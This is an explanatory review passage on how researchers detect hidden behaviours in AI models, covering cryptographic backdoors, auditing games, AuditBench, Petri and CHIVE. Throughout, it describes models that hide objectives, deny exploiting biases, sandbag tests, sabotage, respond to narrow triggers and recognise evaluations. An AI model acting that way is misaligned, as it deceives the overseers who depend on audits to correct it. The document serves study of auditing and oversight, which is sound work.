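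Testing can be even less reliable when someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company could build in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, gets it approved. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a company could do this to any classifier in a way the bank could not discover by testing.

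The proof relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no realistic computer could find even one application on which the altered network and the original give different answers. The altered network is therefore just as accurate on ordinary applications. Someone without the key cannot make a new doctored application, even after seeing several. These results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer, which cryptographers routinely assume but nobody has proved.

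This first result covers only people who send inputs and read outputs. Someone with the weights might still find the backdoor, which is one reason to study a network's internals. But Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, with two specific ways of training simple networks, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from an inspector who has the complete network and all the training data. No efficient method can distinguish the network from a clean one, again assuming that certain problems are hard to solve. So internal inspection cannot guarantee finding every backdoor either.

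The second result does not cover transformers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. Both results also require a trainer who deliberately hides something, and cryptography does not hide a behaviour that a model picks up by accident. Even deliberate backdoors may be easier to find if someone plants them through doctored training examples, which, judging by existing defences, would probably leave detectable traces.

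Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for ways to make backdoors harmless without detecting them. One way is to add random noise to each input, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change to the input the backdoor needs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

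Researchers train a behaviour into a model and ask others, who don't know what it is, to find it. This measures how well people find behaviours in the models they are likely to encounter, which proofs about what is possible don't show.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an audit of this kind in March 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught a version of Claude that the systems scoring a model's answers during training had 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The biases were invented, but the model learned to exploit them and to deny doing so. Four teams then investigated it. The three that had its weights and samples of its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed despite a lot of effort.

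The result favours access, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had training data. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that attempted the same audit. It succeeded in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to its success, so this experiment doesn't show how much the weights contributed either.

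Some methods that use only outputs also revealed the secret. The model had learned to hide its objective when answering as an assistant, but it revealed the objective in 1.2% of samples when the researchers had it write the user's next message. Describing the assistant in the third person worked in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained for *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. A sparse autoencoder did find a feature that was active when this model exploited a bias. However, the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and the team did not run an audit, so they don't know whether it would have helped anyone find the secret.

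The teams in Anthropic's audit all knew that their model was flawed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors also had to recognise normal models. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did badly on certain tests. After 160 hours of work studying outputs and using probes, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the 2.5 they would average by tossing a coin.

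The probes did better than the methods that used only outputs, and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tasks. They also wrongly flagged some models that behaved oddly but weren't sandbagging. The most useful method was to train each model briefly on a single correct answer from the test. This always restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which made it less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing it.

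*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior, so the result is little evidence that auditing would catch models that hide what they do.

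### A benchmark for auditing tools

These audits involved only a few models each. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, to compare auditing tools. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

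With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools also used only outputs. One has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, while a helper model supplies many varied texts, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Having the model write the user's messages, again with a helper, gave 53.2%, and choosing the first words of its replies gave 51.6%. Without the helper, these three tools were no better than chat.

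Tools that read or change internal activity did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the text-continuation tool reached 86.6%. On models trained more thoroughly against confessing, the internal tools slightly lowered the agent's average success rate. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3% overall, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. On the group of models hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

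One planted behaviour had a narrow trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for examining its internals helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts. In this case, a method that used only outputs revealed both the trigger and the response.

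Another model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. When the agent could only chat with the model, it found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts. Features from a sparse autoencoder pointed the agent towards AI policy and raised the number of successful attempts to eight. Two of the output-only tools raised it to 15.

The comparison measures the agent's skill as well as the tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never considered that the model might be cheating. A more capable agent, or a person, might have made the connection. The benchmark also cannot measure false alarms properly, because every model in it has something to find. Taylor and colleagues' auditors struggled most with the innocent models.

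How well output testing works also depends on how researchers planted the behaviour. Having models continue raw text worked best on those that had learned their behaviour from written documents, which are also raw text. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that, among models with planted biases, auditors using only outputs did better on those whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. That advantage could shrink, since OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

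### Automated searches for behaviour

Auditing agents look for a behaviour that someone has planted in a model. Other automated tools search released models without a planted behaviour to find, and their results are close to the catalogue that Holtzman and colleagues asked for.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from short written instructions called seeds. An auditing model turns each seed into a multi-turn conversation with the model under study. Petri then scores the transcripts for how concerning and how bizarre they are, and people or other agents can read the highest-scoring ones. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) lists deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks among the failures that Anthropic and others measure with such tools. Bloom, which followed later in 2025, also starts from seeds but generates tests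 of a particular behaviour. Its developers checked it on a small set of models with planted behaviours.

An earlier Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although people had to read many transcripts to confirm them. It also found behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including the "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards spiritual themes.

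The results of such a search depend on its seeds. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on the AuditBench models with 106 of its standard seeds, many of which give the model an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage. With the resulting summaries, the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 with chat alone. Agents that read the summaries tended to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, and explored less on their own. They scored 30.9% overall, slightly worse than agents without Petri.

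Test conversations can also be easy to tell from real ones. Anthropic asked a judge model to pick out the real transcript and measured how often it chose one generated by Petri, an automated auditing tool, instead. In coding scenarios designed to reveal cheating, the judge chose Petri's transcript 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditing model had real system prompts, tools and code to work with. A more realistic setting helped less in very dramatic or implausible scenarios, because the task itself made it clear that it was a test.

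These are reasons for caution when companies use automated audits as headline evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. A ranking like that can be accurate for the situations the audit covers even if the audit misses a behaviour that no seed would bring out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also criticises an earlier assessment for underestimating evaluation awareness and for drawing most of its evaluators from the same family of models, since they may share assumptions.

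CHIVE, a newer tool that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, depends less on seeds. It starts with whatever prompts a researcher supplies and collects 30 answers to each. A model reads the answers and flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, Google's Gemma kept making the same coding error, and the experiments suggested that misleading parameter names were the cause. CHIVE automates behavioural characterisation and repeats it thousands of times, but the team warns that many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

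### Doubts about looking inside

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to test the more modest claim that tools for reading activations help someone predict what a model will do.

Researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from a target model and a claim that a certain edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour, then asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs, Claude could also use one of three tools that describe the target's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and several ways of setting up the tools.

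The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were normally visible in the transcript already, and the tools' output almost never showed whether one caused the other. A tool helped in the Gemma case because it described the model as generating a number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. In the other cases, the output missed the cause or suggested a wrong one.

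Karvonen and colleagues point out that the comparison puts these tools at a disadvantage. Anyone who can run the edited prompt can get the answer without the tools, but companies mostly use them when they can't check the answer this way. Many of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and a plan to fool a grader might leave a clearer trace. Still, Karvonen and colleagues don't find it encouraging that the tools failed in cases where their answers could be checked.

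Their results matter for system cards, which sometimes say that a model "viewed" a forbidden step as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the step otherwise, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues treat such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also recommend that system cards separate what a reader could see in the transcript from what only the tools revealed.

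This criticism applies less to interventions. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's representations of being tested, it could count how often the model then cooperated with harmful requests, without guessing the cause from a description of the model's activity. The count still came from the model's outputs on requests that people had chosen.
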